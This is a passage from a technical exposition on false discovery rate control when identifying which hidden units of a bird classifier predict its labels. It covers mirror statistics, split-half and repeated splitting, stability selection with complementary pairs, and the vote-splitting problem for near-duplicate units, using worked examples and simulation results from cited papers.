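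Under the two conditions introduced earlier, independent estimates and symmetry around zero for null units, a null unit's $M_j$ is as likely to exceed $t$ as to fall below $-t$. The number of units below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of null units above $t$, and the estimated share of false finds is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) = \frac{\#\{j : M_j < -t\}}{\#\{j : M_j > t\}}.$$

If 60 units score above $t$ and six score below $-t$, about six of the 60, or 10 per cent, are probably null. This estimate tends to be slightly too high, because a relevant unit occasionally scores below $-t$ too. To keep the false discovery rate at a target $q$, the analyst chooses the smallest $t$ for which the estimate is at most $q$ and selects every unit above it. An error that scales every standard error by the same factor changes $t$ but not the selection, because it multiplies all the scores by a constant.

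The guarantee holds only in the limit of many units, but the bird classifier has just five relevant ones. At a target of 10 per cent, the rule usually stops at the first negative score, because one negative among fewer than ten positives is too many. On average, one null unit ranks above that score and is selected. If the five relevant units outrank every null unit and the null units' signs behave like independent coin flips, roughly 15 per cent of the selected units are null on average. A stricter rule, used with a related method called the knockoff filter, adds one to the number of negative scores. At a target of 10 per cent, it selects either at least ten units or none, so here it would often select none.

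The null scores must also not be too strongly correlated with one another. If ten null units all respond to the same quirk of lighting, their weights will tend to agree or disagree together, so all ten may score above $t$, with none below $-t$ to reveal the error. Dai and colleagues' proof excludes the extreme case in which the null units form a few groups with constant correlation inside each. Their method still performed well when they simulated such cases, often better than its competitors.

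Their main simulations used linear regression with 800 observations and 1,000 or 2,000 features, 50 of them relevant. A single split, repeated splitting, the knockoff filter and a method based on p-values all stayed within the 10 per cent target. The knockoff filter and repeated splitting had the most power. Repeated splitting did better when the features were strongly correlated or the signals weak, and the knockoff filter did better in the opposite conditions.

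The knockoff filter compares each feature with an artificial copy, and making good copies requires knowing how the features vary together. When Dai and colleagues drew features from a heavy-tailed distribution but made the copies as if the features were normally distributed, the filter exceeded its target false discovery rate, while repeated splitting did not. This is encouraging for using repeated splitting on hidden units, whose activations are often zero on most examples and very large on a few. However, the simulated outcomes were continuous, and a bird classifier predicts classes.

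### Why logistic regression can break the symmetry

Logistic regression has no finite solution if some combination of units separates the two classes perfectly, because the fit keeps improving as the weights grow. When the labels are unrelated to the activations and the classes are of equal size, perfect separation is almost certain in large samples once there are more than half as many units as images. With 1,000 images in each half, the regression can therefore use at most about 500 units, and fewer if some of them predict the label well. Splitting makes the problem worse because a finite solution may exist for the full data but not for either half. *A Scale-free Approach for False Discovery Rate Control in Generalized Linear Models* encountered the problem in an unsplit set of 2,400 cells, when it used 500 genes to distinguish hormone-treated cells from untreated ones.

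When a solution exists, having many units biases the weights of relevant units and makes all the weights noisier than the classical formulas predict. The mirror statistic still works because a null unit's weight remains centred on zero in large samples. In the paper's simulation with 3,000 observations and 500 features, 50 of them relevant, classical p-values led to too many false finds, while data splitting did not. With 500 observations and 60 features, classical p-values met the target for false finds and had the most power. An ordinary test may therefore be the better choice when the images far outnumber the units.

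A penalty guarantees a usable fit but can destroy the symmetry. It shrinks the weight of a relevant unit, which leaves part of that unit's effect unexplained, and a null unit correlated with it then picks up some of the remainder. Least-squares regression with a penalty $\mu$ on squared weights shows the size of the effect. If a relevant unit has a true weight of 1 and a null unit has a correlation of $\rho$ with it, the null unit's weight in a very large sample is

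$$\frac{\mu\rho}{(1+\mu)^2 - \rho^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the null unit's weight is 0.16, against 0.60 for the relevant unit. Both halves will give the null unit a weight near 0.16, so its two weights almost always agree and it adds almost nothing to the count of negative scores. An L1 penalty can have the same effect, for example when a null unit has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two equally important relevant units that are uncorrelated with each other.

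Rare classes and rarely active units cause another asymmetry. Suppose that, in each half, a class has ten of the 1,000 examples and a null unit is active on 20. The chance that none of the 20 belongs to the rare class is about 82 per cent, and the unit then gets a negative weight for that class. The two halves therefore agree in sign about 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. Sparse autoencoder features are especially prone to this because many of them are active on very few examples.

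### Ways to restore it

For linear regression, Dai and colleagues select features with an L1 penalty on one half of the data, then fit only the selected features on the other half without a penalty. Their method requires only one of a null feature's two weights to be distributed symmetrically about zero. The unpenalised weight meets this requirement if the selection includes every relevant feature. If the selection misses one, the weights of null features correlated with it include part of its effect and are no longer symmetric about zero.

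For logistic regression, *A Scale-free Approach for False Discovery Rate Control in Generalized Linear Models* corrects the penalised weights instead. Its debiased estimate is

$$\hat b^{\,\mathrm{d}} = \hat b - \hat\Theta\, \nabla L(\hat b),$$

where $\nabla L(\hat b)$ is the slope of the average loss at the penalised solution and $\hat\Theta$ estimates the inverse of the loss's curvature. The correction moves each weight approximately to where it would be without the penalty. In simulations with 800 observations and 2,000 features, splitting with these weights met a 10 per cent target, while p-values from the same kind of estimate did not. The proof assumes that few features are relevant and that each is directly related to only a few others. The second condition may well fail for hidden units trained together in one network.

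The same paper also covers the Gaussian mirror, a method that doesn't split the data. It replaces a unit's activation $x$ with two noisy versions, $x + cz$ and $x - cz$, where $z$ is random noise, and includes both in one fit on all the data. A suitable $c$ makes the two resulting weights approximately independent, so they can replace the weights from the two halves. This works whenever the full data allow a finite solution, but each unit needs its own fit, so 1,000 units need 1,000 fits instead of two.

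Molinari and Thoresen (2025), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic*, also fit the full data, and only once. They start from a prior that favours weights near zero and estimate a probability distribution for each weight given the data. They then compute mirror statistics from pairs of values drawn from this distribution. With 500 observations, 1,000 features and a two-class outcome, their method met a 10 per cent false discovery rate target and found almost 70 per cent of the relevant features. They have not yet proved that it controls false discoveries in general.

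Their method is less suitable for testing replication. Both values in a pair come from a distribution fitted to the same data, so a chance pattern in those data affects both. If it shifts a null unit's distribution away from zero, the pairs will tend to agree, and only the prior counteracts this.

Molinari and Thoresen also tested ordinary data splitting on a linear problem with 300 observations and 1,000 features, 50 of them relevant. The method missed its target and found few of the relevant features. This conflicts less with Dai and colleagues' result than it seems to, because each half had only three observations per relevant feature, compared with eight in the earlier simulations, which made the selection step much more likely to miss some relevant features.

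*PRADAS* (Guo, Lin and Liu, 2026) offers a more general repair that does not require a null weight to be symmetric around zero. For each unit, the analyst computes a statistic on the second half of the data and an artificial counterpart. If the unit is null, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The analyst then uses the first half to guess which of the two is real. For a null unit, the guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the analyst can estimate false finds from wrong guesses instead of negative mirror statistics. Ordinary sign agreement is a special case, in which the counterpart of a weight $b$ is $-b$.

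Guo and colleagues suggest several ways to make the counterpart. One is to generate new labels from a model without the unit, keeping every total that this model uses fixed. For logistic regression with continuous activations, usually only the original labels match those totals exactly, so the real and artificial statistics would be identical. Another is to replace the unit's activations with random draws that depend only on the other units' activations. This permits any kind of fit, including a penalised one, but requires a good model of how the activations vary together. Such a model is easier to build for hidden units, because the owner can run the network on any number of unlabelled photographs.

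### A split-half filter for preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied a split-half filter to sparse autoencoder features at a much larger scale. They studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. Developers train language models to favour the chosen responses, and the models may also pick up incidental habits such as flattery or heavy formatting. The researchers wanted to find such habits in the data before training.

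They grouped about 65,000 features into 814 clusters of features that tend to be active together, and most of the 259,842 examples into 512 clusters according to which features were active in either response. They grouped the examples without the preference labels, to avoid using the labels twice. For each combination of a feature cluster and a data cluster, they measured how much more often the features were active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data, to remove general effects such as chosen responses being longer. The result, $\Delta$, is a difference between averages and, unlike a refitted output weight, is not adjusted for other features.

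To check replication, Bhalla and colleagues computed $\Delta$ separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows of the dataset. A combination passes if

$$|\Delta^{\text{even}}| > 10^{-6}, \qquad |\Delta^{\text{odd}}| > 10^{-6}, \qquad \operatorname{sign}(\Delta^{\text{even}}) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta^{\text{odd}}).$$

They then rank the survivors by the smaller of the two effects, so that an effect confined to one half cannot reach the top.

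The threshold of one millionth is so close to zero that the filter checks little more than the sign, so about half of all null combinations should pass. If none of the 416,768 combinations were real, roughly 208,000 would still pass. The other default filters require at least ten features and at least 25 examples per cluster. Neither tests for significance, and the second excludes nothing in this dataset because the smallest data cluster has 28 examples.

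The result depends mostly on the ranking, which favours small clusters because their averages are noisier. In the cluster of 28, each half has about 14 examples. If the scores there were pure noise, one or two of the 814 feature clusters would show a same-sign effect of more than half a standard deviation in both halves. A real effect of a fifth of a standard deviation in the largest cluster, with 2,025 examples, would rank below these chance effects despite having a z-score above 6 in each half.

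Bhalla and colleagues also compute a z-score for each combination on the full data. Users can rank by it, but by default it excludes nothing. They prefer to rank by the smaller effect because a huge cluster can give a trivial difference a large z-score. The two measure different things, and requiring a minimum z-score before ranking by effect size would use both. However, the z-score treats every example as independent, and the alternating split does not correct for this. If related examples, such as several response pairs for one prompt, are in neighbouring rows, the split puts them in opposite halves, where they produce the false agreement that the filter should catch.

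## Repeating the split and setting a selection threshold

Whether a unit passes a split-sample test depends partly on which images land in which half. Suppose unit A has a z-score of 4.24 on all 2,000 images, and the analyst requires a z-score beyond 2.5 in both halves. Each split gives unit A scores of $3 + e$ and $3 - e$, where $e$ varies from one split to the next with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. Unit A passes when $e$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens in about 52 per cent of splits. Two analysts who split the same images independently would disagree about unit A half the time.

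Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call this a "p-value lottery". They studied a method that picks features on one half of the data and computes p-values for them on the other half. In one application, they used data on 287 DNA segments to look for which of 195 short DNA patterns predict how strongly a protein binds to a segment. With a single split, they found no pattern significant at the 5 per cent level, but when they combined many splits, they found one.

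If an analyst repeats the split many times and accepts every unit that passes at least once, more sampling accidents will be accepted than with a single split. With enough splits, a unit passes at least once whenever its z-score on all the images is beyond $2.5\sqrt{2}$, or 3.54. Out of 1,000 null units, 0.4 would do so on average, about five times as many as pass a single split. The analyst therefore needs a rule for combining the results.

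One valid rule is to double the median of a feature's p-values across splits, with each p-value already corrected for the number of features tested. This works because of Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches $t$ with probability at most $m/t$. A null feature's p-value falls below 0.025 in at most 2.5 per cent of splits on average. The share of splits with such a p-value therefore reaches one half with probability at most 0.025/0.5, or 5 per cent, however strongly the splits depend on one another. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann recommend a more flexible version, which searches for the most favourable quantile and multiplies the result by about four to correct for the search.

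In their simulations with 50 splits, this version usually found slightly more relevant features than a single split and made false selections far less often. When there were fewer than about 1.5 observations per feature, it also found considerably more relevant features than an ordinary test on all the data, because selecting features on one half of the data leaves fewer to fit on the other. But with 100 observations, 200 features and a weak signal, it found almost none of the ten relevant features. Dai and colleagues also found it often too conservative in their own simulations.

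### Keeping units selected in both halves

Penalised fits give a list of selected units but often no reliable p-values. Fan, Samworth and Wu (2008), in *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection*, use only such lists. In each half of the data, they rank variables by how well each one predicts the outcome on its own and list the best $d$. They then keep the variables that appear on both lists.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of relevant units, so that $p - |\mathcal{A}|$ of the $p$ units are null. If $d^2$ is no larger than the number of null units, then

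$$P(\text{at least } r \text{ false selections}) \le \frac{1}{r!}\left(\frac{d^2}{p-|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^r.$$

For $r = 1$, the proof starts from the fact that a list of $d$ units contains at most $d$ null ones. If every null unit is equally likely to be on the list, each is on it with probability at most $d/(p-|\mathcal{A}|)$. The two halves share no images, so a given null unit is on both lists with probability at most the square of this. Summing over all the null units, the expected number on both lists is at most $d^2/(p-|\mathcal{A}|)$, and the probability of at least one false selection cannot exceed this expected number. For larger $r$, the same argument applies to groups of $r$ null units.

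The step from "at most $d$ null units on the list" to "each has the same probability" needs an exchangeability condition. For $r = 1$, every null unit must have the same joint distribution with the label and the relevant units. For larger $r$, this must hold for every group of $r$ null units.

With 980 null units out of 1,000 and $d = 10$, the bound on the probability of any false selection is about 0.10, and the bound for two or more is about 0.005. However, a list of ten cannot hold all 20 relevant units. Doubling the lists to 20 units raises the bound to 0.41, and at $d = 32$ it exceeds 1 and is useless. Adding null units makes the bound smaller, which Fan and colleagues call a "blessing of dimensionality". They add that relevant variables become easier to miss as the number of variables grows.

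Fan and colleagues simulated datasets with 400 observations and 1,000 independent variables, six of them relevant. Using lists of 66, the method kept all six in only 84 per cent of the datasets, whereas ranking on all the data kept them in 99 per cent with a list of just 16. The bound is uninformative for lists of 66, since $66^2/994$ is about 4.4. Fan and colleagues therefore ran a penalised fit on the selected variables, and the final models had a median of six variables.

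### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann replace the single split with many random half-samples. Instead of requiring selection in both halves, they require it in at least a set fraction of the half-samples.

1. Draw a random half of the 2,000 images.
2. Refit the output weights on it with an L1 penalty. Start with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero, and relax it until $q$ units have entered the fit.
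3. Record which units entered.
4. Repeat these steps about 100 times, with the same $q$.
5. Compute the share of half-samples that selected each unit, as an estimate of its selection probability.
6. Keep every unit whose share is at least $\pi$.

Two numbers control the result. A smaller $q$ makes selection harder in each half-sample, and a larger $\pi$ requires more of the half-samples to select the unit. Let $V$ be the number of null units that the procedure keeps. Under two assumptions, its expected value satisfies

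$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

For a network with 1,000 hidden units, this gives the following bounds.

| Units selected per half-sample ($q$) | Threshold ($\pi$) | Bound on expected false selections |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

In the last row, the probability of any false selection is also at most 4.5 per cent, by the same reasoning as before. This guarantee is demanding because it allows at most six units to enter in each half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest fixing the threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, where they found that results differ little, and then choosing $q$ to get the desired bound. This avoids having to find exactly the right penalty, which would depend on how noisy the data are.

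The bound can be far higher than the actual expected number of false selections. Suppose that all 1,000 units are null with independent, reliable z-scores, and that a unit passes in a half-sample when its z-score is above 2.5 in absolute value. On average, about 12.4 units pass in each half-sample. At a threshold of 0.6, the bound is 0.77, while the actual expected number of false selections is 0.15. At a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.19 and the actual expected number is 0.0015.

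### Whether hidden units meet the assumptions

One assumption is that selection does no worse than random guessing, meaning that relevant units make up at least as large a share of the selected units, on average, as they do of the whole network. If five of 1,000 units are relevant and the fit to each half-sample selects 50, the assumption holds when those 50 include at least 0.25 relevant units on average. It could fail if the analyst did not standardise the activations and the relevant units had unusually small ones. Otherwise it seems safe, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that the bound would be only slightly weaker without it.

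The other assumption, that the selection of null units is exchangeable, is harder to defend. It means that swapping one null unit for another does not change the joint distribution of selections. This would hold if the null units were independent with identically distributed activations, or if they were jointly normal with equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. Hidden units are rarely this uniform. Some are active on most images and others on only a few, and some null units are correlated with relevant units while others are not.

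Suppose that correlations with relevant units cause the L1 penalty to give 20 null units a nonzero weight in nearly every half-sample. All 20 will pass a threshold of 0.9. With $q = 50$, the bound is still 3.1, because it depends on the average number of selections but not on how unevenly they are spread across the null units.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that nothing guarantees exchangeability in real data, and they checked the bound on two biological datasets that probably violate it. They kept the real measurements but generated artificial outcomes from 1 to 12 randomly chosen variables, so they knew which selections were false. Over 72 settings with 20 runs each, the number of false selections stayed close to or below their target of 2.5, which is lower than the bound of 4 that their formula gives for these settings. This is encouraging, but they chose the relevant variables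 at random. In a trained network, null units may be correlated with relevant ones more systematically, since training shaped both on the same labels.

### The riboflavin experiment

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate the method with data on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, covering the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of riboflavin (vitamin B2) production. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, using the same shuffle for every gene. This preserved the correlations among the shuffled genes but broke their link to riboflavin production.

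They first fitted a model to all the samples with an L1 penalty and gradually relaxed the penalty. Three of the six unshuffled genes stood out, but the other three could not be distinguished from the shuffled ones. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which optimizes predictions on held-out samples, selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection probability instead, the top four were all unshuffled.

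Chance correlations help to explain the improvement. In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) consider 50 observations of 1,000 independent normal variables. For any given variable, the largest sample correlation with another is typically about 0.46, although the true correlations are all zero. They point out that a variable correlated by chance with a relevant one can replace it in a fit. But the replacements tend to change with the sample, so each has a low selection probability. With 1,000 images in each half, the largest correlation would typically be only about 0.11, so this problem should be milder for the bird classifier than for small biological datasets.

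The randomised lasso, a variant that multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor in every fit, here up to five, placed all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. It is meant for null features that the ordinary L1 penalty would always select because they correlate with relevant features. In a simulation with two relevant features and a null feature correlated with both, the ordinary penalty always selected the null feature once each correlation exceeded 0.5. With random penalties, the null feature's selection probability fell well below those of the relevant features, which stayed close to 1. Random penalties could also help with the 20 correlated null units described above.

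The riboflavin experiment shows that repeated subsampling separates strong associations in a dataset from shuffled ones better than a single penalised fit does. It does not show that the six genes affect riboflavin production. Meinshausen and Bühlmann picked them at random from the 200 genes most strongly associated with production in the same samples, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

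### Complementary pairs

In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) showed how to drop both assumptions. They use both halves of every split instead of drawing each half-sample separately, so 50 splits give 100 half-samples in 50 complementary pairs. This connects stability selection to the two-half method of Fan and colleagues.

For one unit and one pair, let $a = 1$ if the first half selects the unit and $a = 0$ if it does not, and define $b$ in the same way for the second half. Neither $1-a$ nor $1-b$ can be negative, so

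$$0 \le (1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a - b + ab.$$

Now average this over all the pairs. Let $\hat\Pi$ be the share of half-samples that select the unit, and $\tilde\Pi$ the share of pairs in which both halves select it. The average of $a + b$ is $2\hat\Pi$ and the average of $ab$ is $\tilde\Pi$, which gives

$$\tilde\Pi \ge 2\hat\Pi - 1.$$

For example, if 90 per cent of the half-samples select a unit, both halves select it in at least 80 per cent of the pairs.

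Simultaneous selection is much rarer than selection in one half. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the procedure selects unit $k$ on a new sample of 1,000 images from the same source. The two halves of a pair share no images, so both select the unit with probability $p_k^2$, and this is therefore the expected value of $\tilde\Pi$. Markov's inequality then gives

$$P(\hat\Pi \ge \pi) \le P(\tilde\Pi \ge 2\pi - 1) \le \frac{p_k^2}{2\pi - 1}.$$

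A unit with a 5 per cent selection probability has at most a 0.3 per cent chance of passing a threshold of 0.9.

To get a bound for the whole network, the analyst adds these probabilities over all units whose selection probability is at most some value $\theta$. The expected number of such units that pass is at most $\theta/(2\pi-1)$ times the expected number selected in one half-sample. Shah and Samworth recommend $\theta = q/p$, the average selection probability over all units. The bound is then again $q^2/((2\pi-1)p)$, but it applies to units with below-average selection probability instead of null units.

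The argument works for any number of pairs, because the expected value of $\tilde\Pi$ is $p_k^2$ whether the average covers one pair or 50. With a single pair, a unit passes any threshold above one half only if it is selected in both halves, as in Fan and colleagues' method. Setting $\pi = 1$ gives a bound of $q^2/p$, nearly the same as theirs, without assuming exchangeability. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem concerns the share of all possible half-samples in which a unit is selected, which nobody can compute for 2,000 images.

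The generality also allows an analyst to account for signs. An L1 fit selects a unit whenever its weight is not zero, so a unit with a positive weight in one half and a negative weight in the other counts as selected twice. To prevent this, the analyst can treat each unit as two candidates, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. This doubles $p$ without changing $q$, which halves the bound.

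Adding pairs does not improve the basic bound, but it allows a sharper one. If the distribution of $\tilde\Pi$ has a single peak for every unit with low selection probability, the three bounds of 12.5, 3.1 and 0.5 fall to 6.6, 1.1 and 0.17 with 50 pairs. Shah and Samworth also compute an even tighter bound under a stronger assumption about the shape of the distribution. In the simulations they report, the number of low-probability selections exceeded the target in only one setting, where it was 1.034 instead of 1.

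The sharper bound matters when data are scarce. One test of both bounds used gene activity in 40 colon tumours and 22 healthy samples, keeping the two classes in proportion in every half-sample. With $q = 8$ and a limit of 0.5 expected low-probability selections, the basic bound led to an average of 1.1 selected genes, and a classifier using them had an error of about 22 per cent on held-out samples. The sharper bound raised the average to 5.1 genes and reduced the error to about 16 per cent. Calling every sample a tumour gave an error of 33 per cent.

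Shah and Samworth also bound the number of high-probability units that the procedure misses, but only for thresholds below one half. The bound on the number of low-probability units it selects requires a threshold above one half, so no threshold has both guarantees.

### Low selection probability does not mean irrelevance

Shah and Samworth argue that their procedure can only be as good as the selection method it repeats, so at best it keeps the units that this method selects often. Their bound therefore doesn't count every irrelevant unit as an error. It excludes the 20 null units that pass because of the L1 penalty, since their selection probabilities are close to 1. It also excludes unit B, since water in the background predicts the label in almost every half-sample.

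The opposite mismatch occurs when a unit has a real but weak link to the label. If it is seldom selected in half-samples of 1,000 images, its selection probability is low, so the bound counts it among the units to keep out. The same happens to a relevant unit when its near-duplicates are selected in its place.

The bound does cover a typical sampling accident such as unit C, which has a low selection probability unless the fit is biased towards it. To interpret the bound as a limit on accidents, an analyst has to justify assuming that there is no such bias, for example by checking for the biases that penalties and rarely active units can cause.

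### Multiple data splitting

Dai and colleagues use a different method, called multiple data splitting. They run their full two-half procedure on each split, selecting units with large mirror statistics, and then combine the selections across splits. Their purpose is to recover the power lost by splitting, whereas stability selection mainly avoids the need to find the right penalty. Their method also aims to control the false discovery rate rather than the expected number of false selections.

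They combine the splits with an inclusion rate. Let $\hat S_k$ be the set of units selected in split $k$ out of $m$, and $|\hat S_k|$ its size. The inclusion rate of unit $j$ is

$$\hat I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{1}(j \in \hat S_k)}{\max(|\hat S_k|,\, 1)},$$

where the numerator is 1 if split $k$ selects the unit and 0 otherwise. A unit that every split selects along with 19 others has an inclusion rate of 1/20. The rate therefore isn't a selection probability, because it gives less credit for being part of a long list.

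To choose the cut-off for a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the analyst sorts the units by inclusion rate and discards them, lowest first, as long as the discarded rates add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose each split selects the same nine units and a different tenth one. Each of the nine has an inclusion rate of 0.1, and the rates of all the other units add up to 0.1, so the rule keeps the nine and discards the rest.

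The rule works because the discarded rates add up to the average share of discarded units among the selections. If the discarded units are the null ones, this is the average share of false finds, which the selection in each split is already designed to keep within the target. The rule therefore needs a ranking that places relevant units above null ones. Dai and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is controlled in large problems when this holds. When the share of relevant units shrinks toward zero, nearly all of them must rank above the highest-ranked null unit.

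When few units are relevant, the rule can let in false finds. In the bird classifier, an average of about 15 per cent of the units selected by a single split with a 10 per cent target are null. The null units' inclusion rates therefore add up to about 0.15, but the rule can only discard units whose rates add up to 0.1 or less. It would keep the null units with the highest rates unless ties happened to remove them.

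### Fifty complementary pairs in practice

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses complementary pairs in a system that looks for features of DNA and RNA sequences that predict a biological label. The candidates are readable properties of a sequence instead of hidden units, such as whether a certain position holds the base G. The system reduces each model to ten features, then repeats the selection on 50 complementary pairs of half-samples. It reports how many features pass at a range of thresholds, alongside Shah and Samworth's bound.

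One of their tasks used 5,789 stretches of mouse DNA, each 200 bases long. The models had to tell stretches that quickly regain a certain chemical mark after DNA replication from those that regain it slowly. Six of the nine types of interpretable model used some measure of how often the base C is followed by G. Every version of this measure was stable across half-samples, but none of the 800 indicators for a particular base at a particular position were.

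Yet the positional indicators were informative together. Before the reduction to ten features, models that used only these indicators scored a randomly chosen fast stretch above a slow one about 81 per cent of the time, but with ten indicators the figure fell to about 64 per cent. The signal was spread over the whole sequence, so each indicator contributed little and others could easily replace it. A stable list of individual units could mislead in the same way if a network spreads a property over many of them.

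The bound is more useful when there are many candidates. With 800 candidates and ten selected per half-sample, the bound at a threshold of 0.9 is 0.16. With 12 candidates, the bound at a threshold of 0.6 is 42, more than three times the number of candidates. Saveliev and colleagues have the system report when the bound exceeds the number of candidates.

Some of the candidate features raise the problem of circular analysis. A language model generated them from labelled training sequences and, in some versions, from the results of its earlier proposals. The stability check then uses the training and validation sequences without generating new proposals for each half-sample. A high selection frequency is therefore weaker evidence for these features than for the positional indicators, which the system lists in advance without using the labels. A separate check on held-out sequences doesn't have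 this weakness.

Saveliev and colleagues add two controls. The first repeats the check with shuffled labels to see whether the same features are still selected repeatedly across half-samples. The number selected per half-sample is uninformative here because the selection always returns about ten features. The second control generates artificial labels from five known features, which should then rank highest. This shows whether the check could have found a real link of that strength, which helps the analyst interpret a result in which no feature passes.

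### How many splits to use

More splits make the result less dependent on chance in the splitting. If the selection rule is again a z-score beyond 2.5, the share of half-samples that select a unit settles at

$$\Phi(z - 2.5\sqrt{2}),$$

where $z$ is the size of its z-score on all the images and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. (The formula leaves out selections with the opposite sign, which are negligible unless $z$ is small.)

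| Size of the z-score on all 2,000 images | Share of half-samples that select the unit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 93% |

Unit A has a z-score of 4.24 and a long-run share of 76 per cent. The estimate from 50 complementary pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which falls to 0.35 points with 5,000 pairs. But a different set of 2,000 images could easily change the z-score by 1 in either direction, which would change the share to 38 or 96 per cent. Additional splits don't reduce this variation, because they reuse the same images. A null unit that reached a z-score of 4 by chance will have a share close to 68 per cent whether we run a hundred splits or a million.

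Repeated splitting can still recover power lost in a single split. In this idealised case, a threshold of 0.66 on the share is equivalent to a cut-off of 3.95 on the z-score from all the images, so it raises unit A's chance of passing from 48 to 61 per cent.

Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple test of whether averages differ from zero. They compared two features whose p-values on the full data were 0.020 and 0.021. A single split ranked the two in the wrong order nearly half the time, even in large samples. Ranking by inclusion rate almost always agreed with the full-data p-values once there were 5,000 observations. Repeated splitting could at best reproduce the ranking from an ordinary test on all the data here, but it can also be used when no reliable test of that kind exists.

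A moderate number of splits is enough in practice. Dai and colleagues saw little gain in power after 100 or 200 splits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 half-samples sufficient, and Shah and Samworth recommend 50 pairs, partly because the shape assumption behind their tightest bound may fail with more pairs. If fitting time is proportional to the number of images, fitting 100 half-samples takes as long as 50 fits to the full data. This is practical when only the output weights need refitting.

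For combined p-values, the formal guarantee can get weaker with more splits. The review *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) gives the upper limit on the probability of any false selection as the chosen level plus $B\delta$, where $B$ is the number of splits and $\delta$ is the probability that the selection on one half misses a relevant feature. With a level of 5 per cent and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is 10 per cent for 50 splits and 25 per cent for 200. The actual error need not rise with the limit, since the formula allows for the worst case.

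If unit A remains near the threshold after 50 pairs, the owner of the classifier needs more labelled images. Doubling the test set to 4,000 images would raise unit A's expected z-score on the full set from 4.24 to 6, and a unit with a z-score of 6 is selected in about 99 per cent of half-samples.

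## When a relevant unit fails because others carry the same information

More labelled images help a unit like A, whose only problem is a noisy estimate, but they do much less for D and D′, the near-duplicates that respond to webbed feet. Either one alone gives the classifier nearly all the information in the pair, so a fit with an L1 penalty often selects only one. The selected unit can differ between the two halves of the images, and then neither unit looks stable.

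Large networks probably contain a lot of this redundancy. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) reports that in wide, well-trained image networks, a large enough random group of units from the last hidden layer can reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly. Any two such groups carry the same information and differ only by a little uncorrelated noise. A unit can therefore be replaceable even if no other single unit resembles it.

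### Why both near-duplicates can miss the threshold

If D and D′ were identical, weights of 0.2 and 0 would give the same class scores as 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.1. The absolute weights sum to 0.2 in all three cases, so the L1 penalty does not favour any of them. With near-duplicates, small chance differences in the sample determine how the weight is divided between them.

Least-squares regression shows how small these differences can be. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two units, and let $b$ be the weight that one of them would get if the other were unavailable. If D correlates slightly better with the label in a given half, D′ stays out of the fit when its own correlation with the label is lower by at least $(1-\rho)b$. When the two units are equally good in the population, the chance difference between their correlations has a standard error of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$ in a half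 of $n$ images. Each unit's selection probability is therefore about

$$\Phi\left(b\sqrt{\frac{n(1-\rho)}{2}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as before. The table uses halves of 1,000 images and $b = 0.2$.

| Correlation between D and D′ | Halves in which only one enters | Selection probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 65% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 89% | 56% |

When two units have a correlation of 0.95, each is already selected too rarely to meet a 0.9 threshold, although at least one of them is selected in almost every half of the sample. Doubling the number of images raises the selection probability for the most closely correlated pair only from 56 to 58 per cent.

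These are averages over possible datasets. In any one dataset, the chance difference between D and D′ on all 2,000 images carries over into the random halves, so one unit usually enters more often than the other. If the units are so alike that only one of them enters in each half-sample, D's share of the half-samples is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and D′ gets the rest. Both then miss a 0.9 threshold in 80 per cent of datasets. In the other 20 per cent one of them passes, and it is equally likely to be D or D′.

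Statisticians call this vote splitting. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a version of it for a linear model with two noisy copies of an important hidden variable and a third, slightly less important feature. When the first two features to enter the L1 fit are selected, each copy's selection probability tends to 1/2 as the sample grows, while the less important feature's tends to 1. Stability selection therefore ranks the three in the wrong order for prediction. The proof covers only a narrow range of signal strengths, but the paper's simulations show the same problem more generally.

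### How an L2 penalty changes the verdict

An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.04 for weights of 0.2 and 0, but 0.02 for weights of 0.1 and 0.1, so the fit divides the weight about equally between D and D′. The next table compares the options when the two units have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.3 with the label, and both penalties have a strength of 0.1.

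| Fit | Weights of D and D′ in one half | Result across the halves |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Usually about 0.2 for one and 0 for the other | Each unit often drops out of one half |
| L2 penalty | About 0.14 each, give or take 0.03 | Both units agree in sign and size |
| No penalty | About 0.15 each, give or take 0.21 | Each unit's signs agree less than two-thirds of the time |

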